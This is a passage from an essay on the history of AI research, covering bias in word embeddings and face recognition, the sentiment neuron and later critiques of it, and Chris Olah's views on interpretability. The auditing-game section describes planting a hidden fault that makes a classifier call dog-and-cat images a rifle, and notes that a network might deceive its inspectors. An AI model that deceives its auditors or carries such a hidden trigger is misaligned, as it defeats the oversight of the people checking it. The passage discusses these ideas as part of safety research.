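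They also kept the bank example out of their discussion of safety, which starts in the chapter's next section. There they write that the safety issues of an AI confined to one domain are relatively easy to imagine, but that an AI acting in many unpredictable contexts poses a "qualitatively different class of problem". The separation between bias and safety therefore predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed fairness as a related problem in 2016.

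### What word embeddings had learned

A word embedding gives every word a list of numbers, typically about 300, which a program can treat as a direction in space. The training program sets these numbers based on the words that appear near each word, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar directions. Bryson (2017) explains in *FAQ for our semantics paper* that "I need to go home and feed my" can come before "cat" or "dog" but not before "justice". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

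Researchers liked embeddings because subtraction could solve analogies with them. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a program only the pair "she" and "he" and had it search an embedding of Google News articles for other pairs that differ in the same direction. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 pairs it produced. At least half the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, including "queen" and "king", and at least half considered 29 pairs stereotypes, including "nurse" and "surgeon" and "sewing" and "carpentry".

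Caliskan and colleagues wanted a statistical test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair up concepts. They scored a word w by comparing it with two sets of attribute words, A and B:

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

Let A be "man" and "male", and B "woman" and "female". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "programmer" has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 with the words in A and 0.3 and 0.1 with those in B. Its score is the difference between the two averages, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If "engineer" scores 0.1, "librarian" −0.1 and "nurse" −0.2, the first two occupations average 0.15 and the last two −0.15. The test divides this gap of 0.30 by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.16, to get an effect size of 1.9. The largest possible value is 2.

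Four words are too few to show much, because they can be split into two pairs in only six ways, and one split in six would score this well by chance. The actual tests used more words. Eight male and eight female names can be split into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, and the effect size for linking the male names with careers and the female names with family was 1.81. European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41), and flowers more strongly than insects (1.50). The embedding, which other people had built from 840 billion words of web text, reproduced every human association the researchers tested.

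*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises this line of work for its short word lists and notes that many studies have no control group of neutral words. These flaws are a good reason to distrust the exact size of any one effect, but a weaker reason to doubt that the effects exist, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that two embeddings built from different texts by different methods ranked occupations by gender in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81.

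### Should anyone have been surprised?

A network that learns from human writing will presumably learn human prejudices, so social bias may be the least surprising thing anyone has found in one. People made this objection at once. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), Ben Schmidt, whom Bolukbasi and colleagues credit with independently noticing gender bias in embeddings, called the main finding "not especially surprising". Caliskan and colleagues concede that corpus linguists had long known that collections of text capture cultural stereotypes. In a 2016 post on a Princeton blog, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan described the result as perhaps surprising but "inevitable".

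Yet the people who built and used embeddings had missed it. Adam Kalai, one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, wrote in the Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) that the team had "stumbled across" their results. He added that people had written hundreds of articles repeating the king and queen analogy without noticing the sexism in the same embeddings. Bryson thought her team's first contribution was to ask the question at all. Narayanan said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that people designing systems can easily overlook such biases.

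A designer could have predicted the common stereotypes, but would have had trouble predicting the details from the text. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend to leave out what they take for granted. Counting word pairs would therefore suggest that "nurse" is a masculine word, but the embedding places it closer to "female". Bias also spreads to words that have no gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender.

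The objection therefore counts against the claim that designers *cannot* know what training will produce. Anyone could have predicted the broad pattern, unlike the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs. But the objection does not count against the weaker claim that designers *did not* know, which is enough to cause harm. The experiments by Caliskan and colleagues were also limited to associations that psychologists had already documented in people, so they could confirm a suspected bias but would not reveal one that nobody had thought to look for.

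### Errors in recognising people

According to the New Statesman, Google Photos was criticized in July 2015 after its image recognition software labelled Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both black, as gorillas. The forum post *Book Review: “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* attributes the error to a shortage of black people in the training images.

A shortage like that makes a higher error rate predictable, and a similar error had occurred in 2009, when a Nikon camera displayed the message "Did someone blink?" to its Taiwanese-American owner. But a shortage doesn't explain why the software applied the label "gorilla" rather than another wrong one. If training only counts errors, calling a person a gorilla is no worse than calling a person a seal. The first is an insult because of a history of racism that the training objective left out, so the case resembles a badly specified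 objective as much as it does bad data.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru systematically looked for errors in commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded them by skin type, and ran them through the programs.

| Program | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
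|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

VRROOM's *How We Made AI As Racist And Sexist As Humans* traces such failures to human inattention, which carries over into the programs with the data. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of faces and 86% of another, so a gap in accuracy between groups was predictable. Its size was surprising because an average conceals it. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 35% among them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

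*Gender Shades* does not fit neatly into the argument about unforeseen contents. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs from outside and found that the programs performed much worse for some people than for others, but did not find a rule or feature inside the networks. Their result supports the premise that ordinary tests miss important failures, but it is weaker evidence about what training adds to a system.

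### AI that learns its values from text

Hibbard had hoped in 2006 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus. Word embeddings had learned something like a consensus, and it included prejudice. In the Princeton post, Narayanan divides the learned associations into prejudices, facts about the world and harmless preferences, and says algorithms have no good way to tell these apart. The factual associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in the job. A system that inferred from its training text how things should be would have no reason to treat that pattern as something people want to change.

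In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, Bryson (2017) argued that society decided to let women have careers through explicit negotiation, rather than relying only on what had been true in the past. An AI that learns about the world from culture and then acts in it may similarly need two layers, one that absorbs enough of the culture to understand the world and another that holds explicit instructions about what society now accepts. She compared this to the text prediction on a phone, which guesses the next word from common usage but will never complete certain words.

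In the *Science* paper, Caliskan and colleagues make the same recommendation more formally. They expect any system that learns enough language to understand and produce it to also acquire historic cultural associations, some of them objectionable. They write that further concerns may arise as AI gains agency in society, and they end by urging caution about using modules built by unsupervised learning (learning without labels) in decision-making systems.

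This passage is the closest any of the bias papers comes to a warning about unforeseen contents in trained systems. It generalises from one discovery to a whole class of trained systems, and its last sentence isn't limited to prejudice. It falls short only if safety is defined narrowly, because the harm the paper describes is discrimination.

Other language researchers also describe bias in terms that alignment researchers would recognise. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (Ferrer, Such and Criado, 2019) starts from the need for AI agents to respect human values and proposes research on how to check whether an agent has inherited biases from language.

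The Google case shows a weakness in Bryson's second layer. The forum review quotes a 2018 *Wired* report that Google Photos still had the label "gorilla" switched off by hand, three years after the complaint. This is an explicit rule on top of a learned system, much like the one that stops a phone from completing a swear word. It prevents one known insult but doesn't change what the network learned. A list of forbidden outputs can only include what somebody has already thought of, so it is a poor defence against learned content that nobody foresaw.

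### Why accident researchers left bias to others

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and expected a "fruitful intersection" with their own subject. Their definition of an accident would cover some of the cases above, since Google did not intend its software to insult its users. Their section on distributional shift includes the example of a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as unproblematic.

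One reason accident research was separated from work on learned social bias is that the two dealt with different kinds of systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on agents that act directly on the world, such as programs that control industrial processes, because people may be unable to correct the harm they cause. It describes systems that only make recommendations to people as typically having "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Programs that recommend mortgage applications for approval or rank CVs belong to this second group.

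Another reason for the separation is that a biased system may be doing what its designers trained it to do. An embedding that associates nurses with women accurately reflects its training text. The association doesn't come from unfamiliar data or a loophole in the system's score, so a researcher studying malfunctions could reasonably leave it to others.

People also disagree about what a fair system would do. Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a review of Christian's book, points out that people's intuitions about fairness conflict when they try to turn them into exact criteria for software. Suppose that 50 of 100 borrowers in one group will default, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags risky borrowers, and in both groups it catches 80% of the defaulters and is right about 80% of the people it flags. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. In the second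 it flags 20, 4 of them wrongly. A borrower who would repay therefore has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group (10 out of 50) and a 5% chance in the second (4 out of 80). The flags are equally accurate in both groups but the risk of being wrongly flagged is not equal, and debugging the program can't settle which kind of equality matters more.

The first of these reasons is the weakest. A recommendation does as much damage as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it, and a bank may buy the program so that nobody has to examine each application. The person it harms may never find out. In PBS's *Ghosts in the Machine*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil points out that rejected job applicants will probably never learn why they failed, and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a machine's decision.

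### Bias as a question of power and responsibility

Many of the researchers who studied bias cared less about whether anyone had foreseen it than about who should decide what to do. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a technical remedy. They found a direction g in the embedding that captures gender, and removed it from every word w that ought to be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the result to its original length. After this step and a second one that evens out pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", a word like "babysit" is equally close to both words in each pair. Kalai noted that people could use the same tools to amplify a bias.

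Bryson (2016), in *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, was uneasy about correcting bias in the language AI uses. People pick up language from what they hear, so a machine that speaks in corrected language might gradually change how they talk and think. Academics, editors and bodies such as the Académie française have long tried to do this openly. She asked whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them. She also worried that an AI whose words meant something different from everyone else's would be harder to understand.

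Narayanan argued that removing bias from an embedding necessarily damages meaning, and that society should instead change how a system acts on what it has learned, with ethicists and specialists in each field taking part. Schmidt approved of the modesty of this advice but thought it let engineers off too easily. He wrote that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program should not discriminate, and that telling engineers to consult one first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also doubted the theory behind the advice, because closeness between two lists of numbers is not meaning. In a later update to her announcement of the draft, Bryson (2016) called the *Science* version more accurate and credited the journal's reviewers and editors. She kept the theory, however, and in April 2017 still wrote that the way people use a word could be a valid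 definition of its meaning.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, criticised many of them for not explaining which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. It advised researchers to start from the power relations between the people who build such systems and the people whose lives they affect. For those who accept this view, whether a behaviour was surprising is a poor test of whether it matters. A company may sell a program knowing that it works badly for some people, and treating every such case as an accident would excuse the company.

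Accident researchers had a reasonable answer, though they seldom worded it this way. Responsibility matters most when someone could have known and acted, and they were partly studying failures that even careful designers would miss. The two groups often studied the same failure but asked different questions about it.

### Attempts to join the two

By the mid-2010s, people had begun to describe these interests as a division between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The *New Statesman* article that recalls the Google case is an early complaint about this division. It responded to Stephen Hawking, who had just opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge with a warning that AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The article objected that this warning treats humanity as a single group, when what is best for some people may be worst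 for others.

Stephen Cave, the centre's director, and his Cambridge colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the general complaint in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They called the division a mistake and argued that the connections between the two sets of concerns deserved more attention. Much of their case was that how governments and companies handle today's systems will affect how well they can handle more powerful ones.

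In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate questions: whether the research concerns present or future capabilities, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The bias cases show why separating these questions helps. Word embeddings were an existing technology with fairly certain effects, but Bryson's question about who sets the norms of language concerns effects that might take generations. Under the old labels, a reader would group that question with the mortgage program.

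Brian Christian made the strongest case for a shared cause in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). He begins with the bias in word embeddings, a program that predicts reoffending, and the boat that circled in the lagoon, and presents all of them as systems that learned something other than what people meant. A description of the book by Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency, applies the term "alignment problem" to programs that reject CVs until, "years later, we discover that they have inherent gender biases". That phrase is about as close as this material comes to treating social bias as an unexpected discovery. O'Neil praised the book, as did James Barrat, who had written a book about AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

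Some cases of social bias and some accidents do share a cause. A network that penalises an address and one that relies on a hospital's metal token have each learned a rule that fits the data but that nobody specified, and the same inspection methods could expose either rule. The embeddings fit this account less well, because they learned what the text contained and the problem lies in how people use them. Christian's definition is wide enough to include both kinds of case, but it makes "alignment" cover disagreements between people as well as misunderstandings between people and machines. The disagreement in the borrowers example would remain even if every engineer could read every weight.

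Since then the technical connection has become closer. In January 2023 Bryson added a note to her 2017 post for "the 'how do we control large language models'" crowd, pointing them to her earlier work. Companies now build such models in roughly the order she proposed, first training a network on a vast amount of text and then training it further on human judgements and written guidelines. The second stage is supposed to reduce both prejudice and dangerous behaviour. But Bryson wanted explicit rules that people could examine, and the second stage mostly adjusts the same unreadable weights as the first, so nobody can check by reading them whether training has removed an association or only kept it out of the model's output.

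In February 2025 the British government moved the other way, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announcing that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute, which tests advanced models, still has that name in 2026. That same year, Liu and colleagues' paper on distributional shift listed fairness among the safety problems that such shifts cause, which places bias and accidents in one technical framework.

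## How the sentiment neuron was received

*Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post by five OpenAI staff on 6 April 2017, reported that a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews had learned to tell praise from complaint, and seemed to store this knowledge in a single unit. Unlike shortcuts and social biases, which were usually found because something had gone wrong, the sentiment neuron was found because something had gone better than expected, and nobody wanted to get rid of it. The reactions to it are therefore a good test of whether people at the time worried about unplanned structure in general or only about faults.

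### Training on 82 million reviews

Earlier networks that learned from unlabelled text had been worse than supervised ones at judging sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Radford and colleagues suspected that these networks were too small and had been trained on the wrong kind of text. One well-known network had learned from novels, which have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. So Radford's team trained a large network on 82 million Amazon reviews, written between 1996 and 2014 and containing about 38 billion characters.

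The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and was a type of LSTM, a recurrent design whose units can hold a value over many steps. It read one character at a time. After each character it updated its units and assigned a probability to every possible next character. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

−(1/N) Σ log₂ p(next character)

where p is the probability the network had given to the character that actually came next, and N is the number of characters. After a month on four graphics processors, this average was 1.12 bits. The network was then about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely characters, since 2^1.12 ≈ 2.2. Nobody gave it the star ratings or told it that reviews express opinions, and the figure of 1.12 gives no hint that it had learned anything about them.

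### One unit among 4,096

To find out whether the network had learned about sentiment, the researchers fed it labelled reviews and recorded the values h of all its units after the last character. They then fitted a simple classifier to those values:

P(favourable) = σ(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training on the labels set only b and the w's and left the network unchanged. This classifier was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models.

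According to OpenAI, the classifier also needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an older supervised network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best system. This would matter to anyone interested in capability elicitation, because so few labels brought out an ability that the network's training score did not reveal.

The discovery of the unit came from a detail of the fitting. The researchers had added a penalty to the classifier's error,

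λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

which pushes a weight to zero unless its unit helps enough to justify the cost. They noticed that the fitted classifier used surprisingly few units, and when they looked at those, one stood out. On full-length film reviews from the IMDB website, its final values fell into two clearly separated groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Neither figure was a record, since another system had reached 94.09%, but Radford and colleagues concluded that the network kept almost everything it knew about sentiment in one number.

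The researchers could watch the unit's value change as the network read. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" moved it sharply. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit seems to have responded to completed phrases as well as individual words.

The network could also write reviews one character at a time, choosing each from its own predictions. When the researchers held the unit at its highest value, it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" At the lowest value it produced complaints, including one about a blank package that was "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the Amazon collection had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper prints ten samples but doesn't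 report how often the steering worked, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Limits on other kinds of text

The ability did not extend far beyond short reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple method that counts short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that Yelp reviews cover the hospitality and atmosphere of businesses, which product reviews rarely mention, and that the network tended to classify a long review by its last few sentences.

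The network did poorly on text other than reviews. When it rated how similar two descriptions of pictures were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, against 0.868 for the best system in the comparison. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect better from a network trained only on Amazon reviews. They were equally sceptical that a network trained on romance and fantasy novels would learn the exact sentiment of a review.

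### What surprised the researchers

OpenAI wrote that its researchers were "very surprised" that the network had learned a feature people could interpret, and that predicting characters had been enough to discover sentiment. The researchers had been looking for sentiment all along, and had chosen Amazon reviews to make the network more likely to learn it, but they had not foreseen how cleanly the network would represent it. The sentiment neuron is therefore a weaker example of unforeseen structure than the evolved radio, whose builder had not been thinking about radio reception at all.

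They could only guess at why it had happened. One guess was that sentiment helps with prediction: a network that has registered a reviewer's annoyance can better guess whether "it worked" will continue with "perfectly" or "for a week". Another was that the LSTM design favours single units. Each unit updates its stored value c by a rule of the form

c (new) = f × c (old) + i × g

where g is new information and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the unit keeps and how much it takes in. To remember an opinion for several hundred characters in one unit, the network only has to keep one f close to 1. If it spread the opinion over fifty units, fifty gates would have to stay open together. The paper offers this as a possibility and does not test it. It also mentions that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei had found units in 2015 that tracked the position in a line or whether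 the text was inside quotation marks, and calls the sentiment unit in many ways a scaled-up example of the same thing.

OpenAI's researchers also believed the phenomenon was a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict the next step of their input. If they had connected this to safety, it would have been a warning that such networks may contain things no one foresaw, but neither the paper nor the post mentions safety.

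In the post, OpenAI's researchers called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear", but they did not go on to warn about them. They wanted more of these excellent representations, so they asked which models, training methods and datasets reliably produce them. They called the result a promising step towards general unsupervised learning and suggested training a large network to predict the next frame of a video, which might give it representations of objects, scenes and actions.

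A revised version of the paper, submitted to a 2018 conference, comes a little closer and makes half of the argument about unforeseen contents. In a new section, Radford and colleagues admit that there is "no guarantee" that a network trained this way will learn anything useful for a particular task, because training does not aim at that task. They do not consider whether the network might also learn something its designers do not want. To see how serious the problem was, they trained a second network with a small change to how it represented its weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the first. It seems that people who find such a feature in one network can reasonably expect it in the next network of the same kind.

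OpenAI was working on safety at the time. Some of its staff had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before, and the company had already published its post about the boat that circled in the lagoon. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016) describes a safety session at an OpenAI event that October, co-moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, where interpretability and adversarial examples both came up. So some people at OpenAI connected the study of networks' internals with safety, but they either did not make the connection here or did not think it belonged in an announcement about learning without labels.

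### Little comment from safety writers

Safety writers seem to have published very little about the sentiment neuron between 2017 and 2019. The nearest thing to a reaction came from Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and had co-written its post about the neuron. Four days after the announcement, he called it "a surprising, mysterious result" in *Import AI Newsletter 37* and pointed readers to a Harvard tool for inspecting the network's "mysterious inner states" (Clark, 2017).

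Other items in the same issue contain most of the material for a warning about the sentiment neuron. One, about ActiVis, a tool built by Facebook engineers and Georgia Tech researchers for examining networks, describes "emergent faults" as unavoidable and expresses hope that such tools will reveal unsuspected bugs. Another discusses how people might one day model the internal state of "an emergent, alien intelligence". Clark did not link either item to the sentiment neuron, which appears further down among OpenAI's own news.

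MIRI (2017) highlighted two new machine-learning papers in its May newsletter, neither of them about the sentiment neuron. This suggests that the newsletter's writers did not consider the result one of the month's most important, but a list of only two papers is weak evidence of what they had read or discussed. The press treated the result as good news for the technology. Futurism, a technology news site, expected machines that learn without labels to need less training time and perform better, perhaps as virtual assistants that predict what a user needs.

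There are several plausible reasons for the lack of comment. The feature harmed nobody, and *Concrete Problems* had no category for an ability that a model developed without being trained for it. Writers who worried about opacity, as MIRI had in 2013, could even have found the feature encouraging, because researchers could read a piece of the model's knowledge off one unit and adjust it by hand.

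OpenAI made the most use of the result. In June 2018 it introduced its first GPT language model, saying it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work". It had concluded from that work that training on enough unlabelled text can produce surprisingly useful features. OpenAI trained the new model on several thousand books, then briefly on smaller labelled datasets for particular tasks. Its researchers also tested the model on film reviews without the labelled training. They added the word "very" after a sentence and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This gave the right answer about 80% of the time.

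That announcement's section on drawbacks warns that models exploit biases in their data and still behave in surprising ways on unusual or adversarial inputs. It presents these as limits on performance and does not connect them with the sentiment neuron.

### Deleting the neuron

The criticism that did appear came from researchers who study text processing, who questioned whether the discovery was what it seemed. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of neurons in language networks, lists the sentiment neuron among recent analyses of individual neurons and acknowledges that others had doubted how much individual units matter.

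Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), who worked at Kira Systems in Toronto, tested the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They used the weights that OpenAI had released and fitted new classifiers to all the units, to all except the sentiment unit, and to the sentiment unit alone, on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
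|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and on the Stanford collection accuracy rose slightly. The unit alone was nearly as accurate as the whole network on IMDB, the collection for which OpenAI had reported its single-unit result, but about three points less accurate on the other three. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, fitted a classifier to them on the Stanford collection, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit.

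These results refute the claim that almost all the information about sentiment was in one unit. The original inference had a gap that a standard identity from information theory makes visible. Let Y be the correct label, u the sentiment unit and R all the other units, and let I measure how much one thing reveals about another. Then

I(Y; u and R) = I(Y; u) + I(Y; R given u)

OpenAI's researchers had found that adding the other units to the sentiment unit raised accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. This suggests that the other units held little information about sentiment that the sentiment unit lacked, but they could still have held a second copy of the same information. Nobody could estimate I(Y; R), the information about sentiment in the other units alone, until someone removed the sentiment unit.

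The experiment with random units compares 100 units with one, so it is weaker evidence against the sentiment unit being special than it may seem. Suppose each of the 100 carries the same signal as the sentiment unit, but with random errors ten times as large. If the errors are independent, averaging the units divides the typical error by √100 = 10, and the group does as well as the sentiment unit. The result is therefore compatible with one very informative unit among many weakly informative ones. However, Donnelly and Roegiest also found a few other single units that were nearly as accurate as the sentiment unit, which makes it look less special.

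Another of their tests raises doubts about what the network had learned. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford collection, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words lowered it to 50.30%. A classifier that used each unit's average value over the whole text was more resistant to the added words, though it was usually less accurate on unaltered short reviews. OpenAI had used the units' final values. These evidently reflect the tone of the last few words much more than a reader's verdict on the whole review would, so the classifier relied partly on a shortcut.

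### What the deletion left standing

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, as did the chip company Nvidia, and both found a unit that strongly predicted sentiment. In both copies, the unit had high values for unfavourable text, the reverse of OpenAI's. Since separate training runs also produced such a unit, it was not an accident of OpenAI's run, and the finding that a network can learn sentiment without labels is secure.

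The steering result also stands, because Donnelly and Roegiest did not test it. They hid the unit from the classifier but left it working inside the network, where its value helps to update the other units at every character. Some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. Testing whether the network depends on the unit would require holding it at a neutral value while the network reads or writes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) blurs the distinction between hiding the unit and disabling it when it reports that deleting the unit had little effect on the network's own ability to detect sentiment. It does usefully caution that disabling a unit shows only how a network that learned with the unit behaves without it, not whether having the unit helped the network learn.

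Overwriting the sentiment neuron changed what the network wrote, which is evidence that the network used it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats this as separate from the evidence that the neuron represents sentiment at all. Deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs showed that the same information was available elsewhere in the network, so a neuron can be an effective control without being the only place where the network stores what it controls.

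The network's other units held nearly all the same information as the sentiment neuron, which matters more for safety than the original dispute suggests. If the neuron had tracked something dangerous, an inspector who removed it might have wrongly believed the problem was solved.

Later work on larger models moved away from single units. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the idea that each concept has its own place as largely abandoned, because individual neurons often take part in representing several concepts. Researchers now more often look for a direction, a weighted combination of many units:

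v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_nh_n

A network can represent sentiment as a direction, with a weight for each neuron. The sentiment neuron is the special case in which only one weight is not zero. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) finds a sentiment direction in a small version of GPT-2, with many neurons contributing to it. One of these neurons appears to respond to "however" when it follows something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction such as "don't".

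Some neurons still contribute far more than others. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by their importance for a given emotion and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off two or four per layer sharply reduced the model's internal score for the emotion, and switching off as many as 128 reduced it only a little more. The score measures how the model represents the emotion, not how emotional its writing is, but the result suggests that OpenAI's researchers were right that a few units carried much of the sentiment signal, though wrong that one unit carried nearly all of it.

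## Interpretability researchers on finding unexpected features

Safety writers said little about the sentiment neuron, but some interpretability researchers connected surprising features with safety. The fullest record of their reasoning is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger posted on 1 November 2019. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Olah then led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team.

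*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is a secondhand account, but Olah commented under it that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", so it is good evidence of what he thought that autumn. He asked readers to credit the ideas to the community around *Distill* rather than to him alone, and added that not everyone there would agree with him about safety.

### Four uses for interpretability

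Hubinger lists four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer, starting with the most important.

The first was auditing, or inspecting a network before release, which would let engineers discard a dangerous network and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, after the free second shot in casual golf. Auditing works only if the network is not trying to deceive its inspectors, a danger that Hubinger and his colleagues had described that year in their paper on learned optimisation. He also thought engineers should ideally keep auditing as they build increasingly capable systems, instead of waiting until just before release.

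Olah also hoped that understanding why a network worked would let researchers design the next one deliberately and know more about how it might fail. They had mostly improved networks by trying changes and keeping whatever raised the score. He hoped that what people find acceptable would change too. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but anyone who has seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

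In the comments, Olah admitted that this kind of design was hard to make competitive. His team had found that one image classifier formed all its detectors for three-dimensional curves in one place, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, other people had got much better results by adding layers more or less at random.

Interpretability could also provide feedback during training. Engineers would reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, at the risk of teaching it to look transparent without being so. Model diffing, which compares the concepts used by two versions of a network, could help an overseer follow what changes during training.

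Last came microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned and never let it act.

### The auditing game

To measure progress in auditing, the Clarity team used a game for two researchers, which Hubinger describes roughly as follows.

1. One researcher takes a trained network and secretly changes it. For example, it might now label any image that contains both a dog and a cat as a rifle.
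2. The other researcher receives only the changed network.
3. This researcher may use interpretability tools but may not look at cases that the network gets wrong.
4. The researcher has to work out exactly what the change was.

The ban on looking at errors is the important rule. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 possible pairs, and someone testing its answers would have no particular reason to try dogs with cats. Olah's team wanted methods that would reliably find such a fault.

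Winning the game would still not prove that auditing works on ordinary networks. The auditor knows there is a fault to find, and a fault inserted by a colleague may be easier to recognise than one produced by training. In a real audit, nobody knows the faults in advance, so nobody can check what the auditor missed. Hubinger gives no results for the game.

Researchers audit a trained network because it may have learned something nobody intended, which testing may not reveal. Auditing thus combines the general warning about unforeseen contents with a procedure for finding them. Hubinger's post doesn't quite meet the strict test for such a warning, because the dogs, cats and rifles are a made-up example and he doesn't argue from any particular discovery that networks contain dangerous surprises. Olah was more direct in a 2021 interview, saying that a big part of his motivation was to catch safety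 problems nobody had thought to test for.

### Using a network as a microscope

Most discussion of advanced AI assumed that developers would build agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah thought safety researchers had accepted this assumption too readily. He described an alternative in which engineers train a model to predict a large body of data, and people use interpretability tools to find out what it learned and then decide what to do with the knowledge.

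He explained the idea with Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get translations, but using it as a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages inside it, which the translations reflect only indirectly. Nick Cammarata coined the name "microscope AI", and Olah said Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had strongly influenced the idea.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, thought the main safety benefit was that such a model does not consider the effects of its outputs, so it cannot plan a deception. He also thought it an open question whether any safe training procedure would produce a model that knows enough to be useful. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most of his hopes in the other three uses.

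Auditors treat unplanned structure in a neural network as a possible fault. Researchers using microscope AI look for such structure, because they want to learn things from the network that its designers didn't already know.

A reader asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program much stronger than any human player. Olah had not examined it and called his answer wild speculation, but he thought it "must have abstractions that human Go players don't have or anticipate". He said this was true even of ordinary vision models until somebody took the time to understand them. Studying networks trained on ImageNet, he said, had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart.

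This comment has the discovery and the generalisation that Hubinger's post lacks, but it isn't a warning. The dog-breed features pleased him, and in another comment he wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He was still thinking about safety, since he also said in this comment that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than other models. But he connected the danger with how a system learns and acts, not with the presence of unexpected concepts.

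### Dumbbells, noodles and baseballs

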